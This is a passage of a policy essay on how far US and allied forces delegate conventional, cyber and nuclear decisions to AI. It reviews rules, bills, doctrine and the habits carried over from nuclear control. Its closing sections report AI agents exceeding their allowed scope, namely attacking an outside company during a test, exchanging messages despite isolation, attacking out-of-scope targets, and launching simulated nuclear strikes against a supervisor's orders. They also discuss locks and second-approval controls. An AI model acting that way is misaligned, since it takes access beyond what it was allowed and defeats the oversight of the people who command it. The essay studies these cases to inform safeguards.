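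Biden's and Trump's administrations agreed on little, but both promised to keep a human in the loop for informing as well as executing nuclear decisions, which suggests that the American preference is bipartisan. Russia's objections to undefined terms, and its reported caution before Shenzhen, suggest that it takes the wording seriously enough to avoid being bound by it. Pravda.ru, a weak source, reports that no nuclear-armed state supported a December 2025 UN resolution calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems, because they found its language vague. If the report is right, these governments prefer promises that they word themselves.

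The pledges can still have effects at home. Lieu and Markey, or an officer who objected to a new program, could cite Section 1638 to a president. The pledges may also calm other states. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing, so a credible denial has some value.

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. One safeguard might require two officers to examine the raw data from each sensor, without seeing the program's conclusion, before any warning reached the president. This would restore much of the independence that a shared program removes, but it would use some of the president's seven minutes unless the program had already saved that much time elsewhere.

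## Current practice: delegation to AI in conventional and cyber operations

Warnings of a nuclear attack are rare enough that two officers could examine the raw data behind each one. Conventional forces at war may strike hundreds of targets in a day, and a wrong strike kills people but does not put a whole country at risk. Armed forces therefore have looser rules against mistaken or unauthorized use of conventional weapons than of nuclear ones. In 2026 the Pentagon's leaders began to reconsider the American rules for conventional weapons while some members of Congress tried to write them into law.

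### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It chiefly requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

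The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon but need not control it by hand. An officer could study an area, conclude that the only vehicles in it are enemy tanks, and release a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself. He makes his judgment before the attack, as Eisenhower did when he gave his commanders instructions in advance, and in both cases circumstances can change afterward. A column of refugees, for example, might enter the area after the launch. The directive therefore requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or ask an operator.

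Senior officials must also approve such a weapon twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs do so before formal development. The under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research and engineering in the second approval, before the weapon enters service. This resembles the two-person rule in that several people must agree, but the officials approve a type of weapon rather than each use of it.

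Automated defenses against missiles and aircraft, which have long fired under human supervision, have a standing exemption from the reviews. For other weapons, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The defense act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver in writing within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. In a short war, a weapon could be in use for weeks before Congress is notified.

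The directive does not clearly cover separate software that suggests targets for people to approve, such as the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. For AI in general, the Pentagon relies on a 2021 memorandum with six tenets, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how well project teams follow the tenets. It surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way.

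KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the teams had taken at least first steps. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction", which means a team can ignore them without breaking a binding rule.

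### The revision ordered in June

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to rewrite Directive 3000.09. Two weeks after the deadline, Military Times still described the 2023 version as the current rule, and no new version had become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the revision without publishing it. The fiscal 2024 defense act requires it to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does.

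Two actions by Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, may indicate which way the revision will go. In January he issued an AI strategy stating that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also told the department to make its suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, took this order to imply that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

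A change in definitions could matter as much as a change in the rules. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favors updating the Pentagon's definitions over replacing them. For example, if a new definition excluded weapons that attack only targets on an approved list, those weapons could avoid senior review without any change to the review.

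### AI that acts while people watch

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg News reviewed the document in June, and NDTV carried its account. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then be on the loop, and inaction by a distracted or overloaded monitor would no longer prevent a wrongful strike.

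The drafters' reasons for autonomy fall on the always side of the dilemma. They write that the speed of future war, and adversaries' progress in AI, "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". They also warn against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, hold commanders responsible for what happens in their area, and call for "unambiguous ethical guidelines". The doctrine does not include those guidelines, which might have come with the revised directive.

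A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future, so both can be accurate. But the official did not explain which decisions count as critical. The second claim is also hard to reconcile with missile defenses that fire automatically, unless the official meant only newer AI and not older automation.

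Doctrine guides staffs but does not authorize weapons, so a system like the one described in the new chapter would still need senior approval or a waiver under the 2023 directive. The chapter is better evidence of what planners expect than of what commanders do now. It is also hard for outsiders to assess, because the document is unclassified but unpublished, and the latest public edition dates from 2018.

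### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

Both chambers of Congress put autonomy provisions into their drafts of the annual defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version, approved on June 10, is much more detailed than the House's. It would turn the directive's review process into law and add requirements to the vague phrase about human judgment. People would have to be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control, and the system would have to record which targets it selected and why.

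The committee also wants the Pentagon to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. That would make them easier to find than the nuclear close calls that Sagan had to search for in archives. Another provision orders a study of how AI affects "essential warfighter skills". Officers who stop learning to identify targets without help would be poor judges of a program that does it for them.

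The Senate text would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This is stronger than Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act, which only states a policy, but it covers less of the process. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, and the text would also still allow AI in warning and planning. However, the word "initiate" would make an American dead hand harder to justify.

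The Senate Armed Services Committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and its summary of the bill promises AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, "at scale and speed". The office that would test autonomous weapons under the bill faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon. It would order an updated directive that considers many of the same issues and set up a program for reporting AI incidents. Liang's account of the House bill mentions no ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions.

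The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212, according to *US House passes defense authorization bill* (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026). An attempt to open debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the bill's total cost, which were unrelated to its AI rules. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House text with the Senate committee's text. Negotiators were working on a combined bill in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. No final text was public in early December, so the nuclear prohibition was not yet law and might never be.

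| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Role of people |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | 2023 version is the latest one public; revision overdue or unpublished | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; senior review of weapon types |
| Responsible AI memorandum, 2021 | Guidance without binding force | Oversight and monitoring encouraged |
| Joint targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Approved but unpublished | People initiate now; may only monitor later |
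| Senate committee bill | Not passed by the Senate | Must be able to supervise, interrupt and take over; AI barred from nuclear launch decisions |
| House bill | Passed by the House | Left mostly to a revised directive |

The same bill could speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons. On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He argued that war was changing too fast for the Pentagon's procedures to keep up, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Field (2026) explains in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the Senate committee's bill would permit a similar command without requiring one. The president can create Hegseth's command without Congress, but its special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks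 to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. On December 3 the Pentagon published milestones for establishing the command by October 2027. By then the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee had signaled doubts, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* called support in the bill tenuous.

### Britain's rule

Britain's defense ministry published its policy in June 2022, alongside the AI strategy that allowed for AI in its strategic systems. The ministry opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set on the weapon beforehand. The ministry reasoned that a ship under attack by very fast missiles may have to fire before a person could react.

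The British standard of "context-appropriate" human involvement gives commanders about as much freedom as the American standard of "appropriate levels" of human judgment. The Pentagon is more precise in other respects because it formally defines autonomous weapons and names the officials who must approve them. In 2023, a House of Lords committee urged the British government to adopt a working definition, but the government declined.

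The two countries made opposite choices about coded locks on their nuclear weapons, yet their rules for conventional weapons are similar. This suggests that the speed of modern weapons shaped those rules more than either country's nuclear practices did. However, the two are close allies who consult each other, so they are hardly independent cases.

### Cyber operations as an earlier test

Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, and cyber commanders had to decide how much to delegate well before the current generation of AI. Feaver and Geers saw three reasons for cyber pre-delegation that also applied to nuclear weapons: attacks come fast, they come by surprise, and few political leaders understand the technology. Because malicious code can do its damage before a commander has gathered any evidence, they thought some automated response was inevitable in network defense, where even an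 officer with advance authority would be too slow.

They nevertheless argued that the always/never dilemma does not apply to cyber operations as it does to nuclear weapons. Even a catastrophic cyberattack would probably do far less harm than a nuclear war, and the country already tolerates minor attacks every day. The effects are often temporary and sometimes easily reversed. The attacker's identity is also uncertain, because investigators often trace an attack to a hacked and abandoned computer and can follow it no further, whereas a ballistic missile shows where it came from.

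The lower stakes of cyber operations can support arguments for or against delegation. A mistaken cyberattack does less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, which makes it safer to trust a subordinate or a program with the decision, but a delayed response also does less harm, so there is much less need to delegate. Feaver and Geers gave more weight to the lower harm from delay. They expected cyber commanders to have a harder time than their nuclear predecessors in persuading leaders to give them advance authority.

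Feaver and Geers predicted that if commanders did get delegated cyber authority, it would probably be for defense. Blocking malicious code doesn't require knowing who sent it. When the Pentagon found such code on Central Command's networks in 2008, it suspected a foreign intelligence service, perhaps Russian, but could not be sure. It banned USB flash drives throughout the force, a remedy that didn't depend on who was responsible. A counterattack would have required identifying the culprit. If investigators were 80% sure of the culprit each time, about one automatic counterattack in five would hit the wrong party.

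American policy on cyber operations began to change in 2018. President Obama had required high-level review across the government for cyber operations with significant consequences. In August President Trump replaced his directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, a classified order that reportedly lets the secretary of defense approve many operations within set limits. The defense act for fiscal 2019 authorized the military to act in foreign networks against continuing cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. Cyber Command adopted a strategy called "defend forward", in which it tries to disrupt attackers on networks outside the United States. During the 2018 midterm elections it reportedly cut off the internet access of a Russian organization that ran online influence campaigns. The Biden administration reportedly revised the memorandum in 2022 but kept much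 of the delegation.

Feaver and Geers's forecast was half right. Leaders justified the new authority as defense, but it covers operations on other countries' networks, which Feaver and Geers expected only in exceptional cases. The difficulty of attributing attacks did not prevent this, partly because Congress named four adversaries in advance. The authority also went mainly to the secretary of defense, a civilian near the top of the government, rather than to the operators at the keyboard, who could act faster. How far he has delegated it to subordinates is secret.

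Eisenhower delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in case a decapitating strike prevented the president from ordering a response. Delegation in cyber operations grew without that need, most likely because leaders thought they could tolerate the errors. The Senate committee's bill would go further by letting private contractors run limited operations to gain and keep access to networks, under Cyber Command's authority and the direct oversight of government personnel. Leaders may also consider errors tolerable in many conventional strikes, but the deaths from a strike cannot be reversed.

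### Who is asking for restraint

Most of the formal pressure for restraint in 2026 came from Congress. The Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted text that closely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Members of both parties had sought the ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions since 2023. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong safeguards in the final bill, and human rights groups want safeguards that go further.

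Suppliers have become a second source of limits on the military use of AI, a role that had little parallel when the government designed nuclear weapons in its own laboratories. Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon uses on classified networks, refused contract changes that would have removed its limits on their use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

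An AI supplier can restrain the armed forces only while they depend on it. The June presidential memorandum ordered faster purchasing of advanced models from several companies, so that the Pentagon could switch from a company that set conditions to one that did not. A company can also change its conditions for commercial reasons, and voters have no say in them.

It is harder to tell what commanders want. The Joint Staff's doctrine warns about over-reliance, and officials the GAO surveyed said more access to experts would help them build AI responsibly. Those are requests for better safeguards, but they come from staff officers and project managers. Serving commanders with deeper objections would have little opportunity to voice them in public while the secretary was pressing for speed.

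Allied governments were much less visible in this debate than in the 1950s, when John Foster Dulles feared they might expel American nuclear weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but he has no authority over any army.

Staff shortages have also weakened restraints that formally remain in place. The Pentagon authorized ten positions for its Responsible AI Division in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. In May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department's program to reduce civilian harm had lost staff, that funding for the program's data system had ended, and that a senior committee had stopped meeting.

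### Is approval meaningful at high tempo?

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that a person can approve every strike without controlling any of them. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She cited the war in Ukraine, where AI has cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. The person deciding may lack the time or information to challenge an AI recommendation.

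The faster a program recommends targets, the less time people have to check them. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a program recommends 1,000 targets a day, 20 of them wrong, and that one officer must approve or reject them all in a twelve-hour shift. He has about 43 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, he can properly check only 72 targets, about 7% of the total, and will catch one or two of the 20 errors. He approves the other 18 or 19, and those strikes go ahead. Adding officers would help, but checking every target properly would take 14 officers doing nothing else for the whole shift.

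More automation could make the officer's approval more useful. If a second program picked out the 72 most doubtful targets and 15 of the errors were among them, he would catch 15 errors instead of one or two in the same time. Targeting experts cited by Bloomberg hope for a similar check, such as an automatic comparison of each target with public sources like Google Maps. This would work only if the two programs used different information, since both would make the same mistake if they relied on the same out-of-date map.

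Witnesses and members of Congress most often cite the strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran. A Tomahawk missile hit the school on February 28, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had been inside the base's perimeter until some time between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 it had its own website. American investigators said US forces had probably carried out the strike.

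If someone mistook the school for part of the base, the strike was a mistaken authorized use. Human approval does not prevent such mistakes when the approver works from the same faulty information as everyone else. More than 120 House Democrats have asked whether officers used the Maven Smart System to identify the target, but the mistake could have happened without AI. Steve Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cautioned the commission against treating AI as the source of every such problem. People also set the limits a program works within, including how many civilian deaths commanders will accept.

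People can notice things that nobody thought to tell a machine. The hearing opened with the story of Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader in Iraq in 2004, who came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison had a moment to decide, as a targeting officer might, but an officer reviewing a list of coordinates would have known only that two men were firing a machine gun.

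Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned that small changes in input can greatly change a statistical AI system's output, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct why it recommended a target. Mysyshyn wants testers to find out whether operators can interrupt a system under realistic time pressure. Feldstein wants the Pentagon to check after each operation whether its AI tools identified targets correctly. Figures from such checks would replace the invented ones above, and commanders could use them to decide how many targets one officer should approve in a day. The Pentagon has not released its findings on Minab, so the public does not know whether a program suggested the school as a target or how long anyone looked at it before approving the strike.

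## Reasoning by analogy: would nuclear habits restrain delegation to AI?

An American missile crew needs a code from outside before it can launch, but Pentagon policy lets an autonomous drone choose its own targets once officials have approved that type of drone. People who study both kinds of weapon disagree about whether nuclear caution will limit what the armed forces hand over to AI. Some expect military culture to limit delegation, while others think the caution was specific to nuclear weapons. Another argument is that armed forces will adopt AI because it makes wrongful use less likely.

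### Armed forces that prize control

The argument that nuclear habits will carry over to AI starts with officers' interests. An officer whose weapons act without him loses authority and may be blamed for the results. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, expected a "strong organizational bias" toward human control of nuclear weapons to offset some of the risks of automation. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that armed forces want their weapons to work, and that difficulty validating AI is a key obstacle to its adoption by the US military. Leaders also dislike commitments that would tie their hands in a crisis.

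For decades, American forces have accepted the expense of extra crew members, coded equipment and yearly visits to every silo to keep control of nuclear weapons. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber, particularly for nuclear missions. "I like the man in the loop," he said. This caution may extend to conventional weapons. In one survey, troops who call in air strikes preferred aircraft with pilots aboard to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities, though other military personnel dispute that finding.

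The argument's main weakness is that "control" can mean either ensuring that weapons respond to orders (positive control) or preventing their unauthorized or accidental use (negative control). Commanders prize positive control, but the Joint Chiefs resisted several of the measures that gave the United States negative control. An officer who values obedience above all might welcome a machine that carries out orders without hesitation, so a preference for control could speed delegation as easily as slow it.

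Habits of control can also decay while the rules stay the same. When Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, people had the final say on firing. Army investigators later found a culture of "trusting the system without question". Distrust may not last either. Horowitz expects users of a new technology to be overconfident in it at first, then too distrustful, and finally realistic. As an example of distrust, he cites Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. If he is right, wariness about AI will delay delegation until the systems have a good record.

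The origin of the American pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions is weak evidence of a military habit of restraint, because nobody had to defend human control against a system that officers were eager to buy. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, recalls suggesting in mid-2021 that the government rule out AI for nuclear decisions. Pentagon officials thought this was weird and asked why anyone would do that. They may have found the idea of an AI making the decision so absurd that a promise seemed unnecessary, or seen no point in binding themselves. McGuire thinks the pledge got into the 2022 review almost because they had bigger concerns.

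### Restraint that yields when delay is costly

McGuire comes closest to the opposite view. He insists that a person make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he thinks that simply ruling out fully autonomous conventional weapons is "probably not a militarily viable posture". The history of locks on American nuclear weapons supports a broader version of his point. Civilians imposed most of the locks, on a weapon that nobody has used in war since 1945, and the locks reached Minuteman missiles and submarines only once they had become easier to accept. Conventional commanders fire every day in wartime and can lose a battle by waiting, which the 2026 targeting doctrine gives as a reason for greater autonomy.

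An invented example shows when people should give up control to a machine. Suppose a machine that fires by itself makes a wrongful shot in 1 engagement in 1,000, and one that waits for a person's approval does so in 1 in 10,000, but waiting loses 1 engagement in 20. Delegating then adds 0.0009 wrongful shots per engagement and avoids 0.05 losses, so it is worth doing if a wrongful shot is less than about 56 times as bad as a lost engagement.

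The captain of a ship under missile attack would accept those terms because losing the engagement could sink his ship. A president whose submarines could retaliate hours later would refuse them, because a wrongful launch might start a nuclear war and waiting would do much less harm.

The same arithmetic favors restraint in much of conventional war. If the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, waiting might lose only 1 engagement in 10,000. Delegating would then make sense only if a wrongful strike were less than a ninth as bad as a lost engagement. The need for speed is therefore a much better argument for automating missile defense than for automating strikes on fixed targets, such as the base beside the school in Minab. Armed forces may still use automated missile defense to justify automating those strikes, since both can run on the same software.

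Restraints imposed by outsiders can also last. Minuteman crews have needed an outside code to launch since 1977, long after the people who first proposed one left office. Congress, auditors and AI companies are now pressing for limits on conventional systems. But a software update can undo a limit much faster than engineers could have removed a lock from thousands of warheads.

Delegating conventional military decisions to AI could even weaken nuclear restraint. Horowitz writes that leaders who fear losing a war fought at machine speed before they can make a reasoned nuclear decision might adopt launch on warning or pre-delegate nuclear authority. He also sees reason to doubt this, because nuclear war plans already allow for things going badly in a conventional war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear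 power would keep its pledges, because automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

### AI as a safeguard

People cause most of the problems that negative control is meant to prevent, because they get tired, panic, misread screens and sometimes disobey. Depp and Scharre argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving early warning, if designers account for the limits of both people and machines. Austin Long, a former Joint Staff official, goes further in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), judging the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with that of the existing, partly automated system. He also thinks AI could help prevent weapons-handling mistakes like the one the Air Force made in 2007.

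Automation has already made one safeguard easier to accept. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, and American missiles reportedly pointed at the open ocean. Each country could restore its wartime targets in about ten seconds, so the safeguard barely weakened the "always" requirement that weapons work when ordered. Horowitz and colleagues think this speed helped persuade leaders to agree. But Russian missiles reportedly returned to their wartime targets automatically if someone launched them without a flight plan, so the safeguard gave little protection against an accidental Russian launch.

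A Soviet Cold War program is a warning against relying on AI to check leaders' fear. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built a computer model, VRYAN, to alert leaders when the United States was close to decisive superiority and a preemptive strike would be necessary. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that matched what the leaders already believed. The model turned these reports into numbers, which increased the leaders' alarm, and Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of its forces during a NATO exercise in 1983. A better model would have had the same problem, because the reports themselves were biased.

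Petrov's screens had a simpler flaw. They displayed "launch" and "missile strike", although the satellite had measured only a flash of light. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that displaying a flash instead would have made automation bias less likely, though the officer would have had to interpret it. An AI system that reports an attack with 97% confidence could repeat the mistake more persuasively.

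Whether a state uses AI to prevent wrongful launches also depends on which error it fears more. According to research that Horowitz and colleagues cite, American officials worry most about false alarms from warning systems, while Chinese officials worry most that the systems will miss a real attack. The United States could therefore set the same software to raise fewer alarms than China would.

A ruler might also adopt AI to protect himself from his own officers. Horowitz expects autocrats to see AI as a way to rely less on soldiers who might turn on them, since a few loyalists could run large robotic units from a central post. That would reduce one kind of unauthorized use, but it would also remove people who might refuse a reckless order, so the risk of mistaken but authorized use would rise.

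The argument is strongest for a program that can only stop or question a launch. Such a program adds a check, and its errors would block or delay a valid launch, which is a failure of "always". The danger is that officials will come to trust the program and later let it start actions as well. The roundtable behind the Federation's report considered this kind of "function creep", and the report recommends new review and testing before any support tool is given a riskier job.

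### Nuclear and conventional forces compared

How far the nuclear experience applies depends on five conditions that differ between the two kinds of force.

| Condition | Nuclear forces | Conventional forces | Pressure to delegate in conventional forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one wrongful use | Possibly a nuclear war | Usually deaths at one place | Higher |
| Frequency of use | None in war since 1945 | Up to hundreds of strikes a day | Higher |
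| Cost of delay | Low if some weapons would survive an attack | High for moving targets and missile defense, low for fixed targets | Higher for some tasks |
| Separation of possession from ability | Codes held elsewhere in several states | Rare; whoever has the weapon can usually fire it | Higher |
| Outside oversight | Political leaders control use; some treaties allowed inspection | Mostly internal review, with audits and limits set by suppliers | Probably higher |

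Frequent use leads to more errors, but it also produces evidence of how reliable a system is. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers need about 3,000 engagements without an error. A force that strikes 300 targets a day could collect that many in ten days, if someone checked every result. No nuclear force will ever have comparable data about attacks. Long points out that warning systems can learn from earlier missile launches, but those launches only show what a missile looks like in flight and help little in judging whether a war has begun. Conventional commanders could therefore gain much better reasons to trust a system than nuclear commanders could.

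Oversight is harder for AI than for warheads. Inspectors under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a prohibited Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that no comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

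Four of the five conditions make restraint less likely in conventional forces, and the fifth, the harm caused by delay, does so for some tasks. But in some states the same command networks may serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a program that attacks a conventional headquarters could cut a nuclear one off from its weapons. Such a wrongful strike could be as dangerous as a wrongful nuclear alert, and the officers who approved the program might have thought of it as an ordinary conventional system.

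### An AI commander already holds the codes

A system that advises a commander doesn't need the codes, because he enters them himself when he agrees. A system that commands in his place must already hold working credentials and control weapons that are ready to fire, because it is meant to act faster than he could, or when he is out of reach. If a person withholds a code until he has approved each shot, the system is only advising again and the speed is lost.

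An AI system with authority to order a launch would be in the same position as the commanders to whom Eisenhower gave advance authority. It would pose the same danger, since an invalid order from it would look valid to everyone below. Long calls the Soviet Perimeter system an "algorithmic form of pre-delegation". He imagines a ruler going further and leaving the decision to an AI imitation of himself, which would spare the ruler from naming a human successor. Nobody knows whether such an imitation would decide as the ruler would have.

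An AI commander differs from a pre-delegated general in ways that matter for control. Eisenhower's instructions went to six or seven men, who could use their fullest powers only when they could not reach the president. A military could put an AI system in command of a whole force in ordinary operations, even with a working radio link to headquarters, simply because people were too slow. Copies of the system in many units would also share its faults, whereas people are unlikely to all make the same mistake at the same moment. In 2007 eight F-22 fighters lost navigation and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line, because they all ran the same faulty software.

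A general's subordinates provide some protection, since they may question a strange order. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes banning "AI generals", meaning systems that direct human soldiers, as well as AI control of nuclear launch decisions. A ban limited to systems that direct people would not cover AI command of drones, which has the fewest checks. A soldier with doubts can hold his fire, as Nick Ellison's squad did in Iraq, but a drone won't stop unless engineers have programmed it to.

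Nuclear forces could also delegate decisions to AI below the level of the president. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official for arms control, describes a hypothetical future in which the president approves "option 1A" and autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike the targets. The president would have made the original decision, as the pledges require, but not approved each strike. Vaddi stresses that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now.

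### What "unauthorized" means for a machine

Unauthorized use has so far meant a person firing a weapon they held without a valid order. That definition becomes unclear when the holder is a program carrying out an order. Suppose a commander gives an AI system twenty drones and tells it to stop enemy supplies from crossing a river until noon. It might hit an ambulance it mistakes for a supply truck, which would be an error in carrying out a valid order. It might destroy a bridge crowded with civilians, because that would stop the supplies and nobody had forbidden it. Or it might run out of drones and take over a neighboring unit's.

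Taking over the neighbor's drones is unauthorized use in the traditional sense, although no officer has rebelled. Destroying the bridge is harder to classify, because the order allowed it but the commander would not have. Armies usually deal with such gaps by training officers to understand what their superiors intend. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires the goals of subordinate parts to match those of the whole. By that definition, the commander has lost some control at the bridge, even though every lock and radio worked.

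Three reports from 2026 show that AI agents sometimes go beyond what people have allowed. OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test in July. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored. In September the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that an OpenAI model had attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29% of simulated runs without being asked to, compared with 6% for an earlier model.

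None of these systems commanded weapons. The British institute ran its tests in simulation, with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. Because it counted completed attacks, the rise from 6% to 29% may mean that the newer model was better at finishing an attack, not more inclined to start one. The Hugging Face case is stronger evidence because the victim was real. It shows that a narrow aim, such as doing well on a test, can lead agents to break into systems nobody told them to touch. The model that took the neighbor's drones would be doing much the same thing.

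Evidence about weapons comes only from simulations. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 language models by Xu and colleagues, in which models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands. The models could do this because they had the ability to launch and only an order not to, much as British bomber crews once had working weapons and instructions not to use them. Simulations may overstate how often a model would disobey in a real command system, but engineers who had seen these results would have little reason to rely on instructions alone.

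### Locks and second signatures for AI

Security specialists already propose versions of the coded lock and the two-person rule for AI. The simplest gives a system only the permissions its task requires, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends. The *Playbook* separates permissions from technical access. For example, a program might be able to read a social media site without permission to post on it.

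*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (2026) applies this to an imagined AI assistant on classified networks. If the assistant may not summarize lines that lack a secrecy marking, it can't disclose their contents until a person has reviewed them, but it can still do its job correctly. This resembles a permissive action link (PAL), because the assistant has the files but can't use them in the dangerous way.

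The method works for the assistant because the assistant doesn't need the dangerous ability. An AI commander must be able to fire, so people can withhold only the abilities that its task doesn't require. For example, the neighboring unit's drones could require a different code, held by that unit's officers. The system at the river could then do no more damage than its own twenty drones could, however badly it misread its orders. The code would not protect the bridge, though, because those twenty drones could reach it.

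Such a lock belongs in the drones, because a program might get around a restriction in its own software. The people who hold the codes would still be a weak point. The *Playbook* warns that a highly capable system could manipulate poorly informed users into granting it more permissions. During a battle it might not need to manipulate anyone, since an officer who sees it run out of drones may willingly give it more.

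*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed set of rules for protecting advanced AI, would require two authorized people for sensitive commands and for operations on a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. This would make it harder for one corrupt employee to steal or alter a military model, and altering it could affect every weapon it commands. The rule would not help if a model behaved badly even though no one had tampered with it. The standard also repeats official American guidance that organizations should consider the risk of requiring two people when safety demands an immediate response, a concern similar to Lemnitzer's 1962 objection to locks.

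Requiring two AI agents to agree would be faster than requiring two people, but a much weaker safeguard. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that agents trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots and be vulnerable to the same deceptive inputs. If a second agent repeated 80% of the first one's errors, requiring its consent would prevent only a fifth of them. The 2026 attack suggests a worse problem. More than half of the agents joined in, so an agent that needed a partner's approval for a forbidden act would probably have found one. A second agent is more useful if it comes from a different developer, sees different data and cannot exchange messages with the first.

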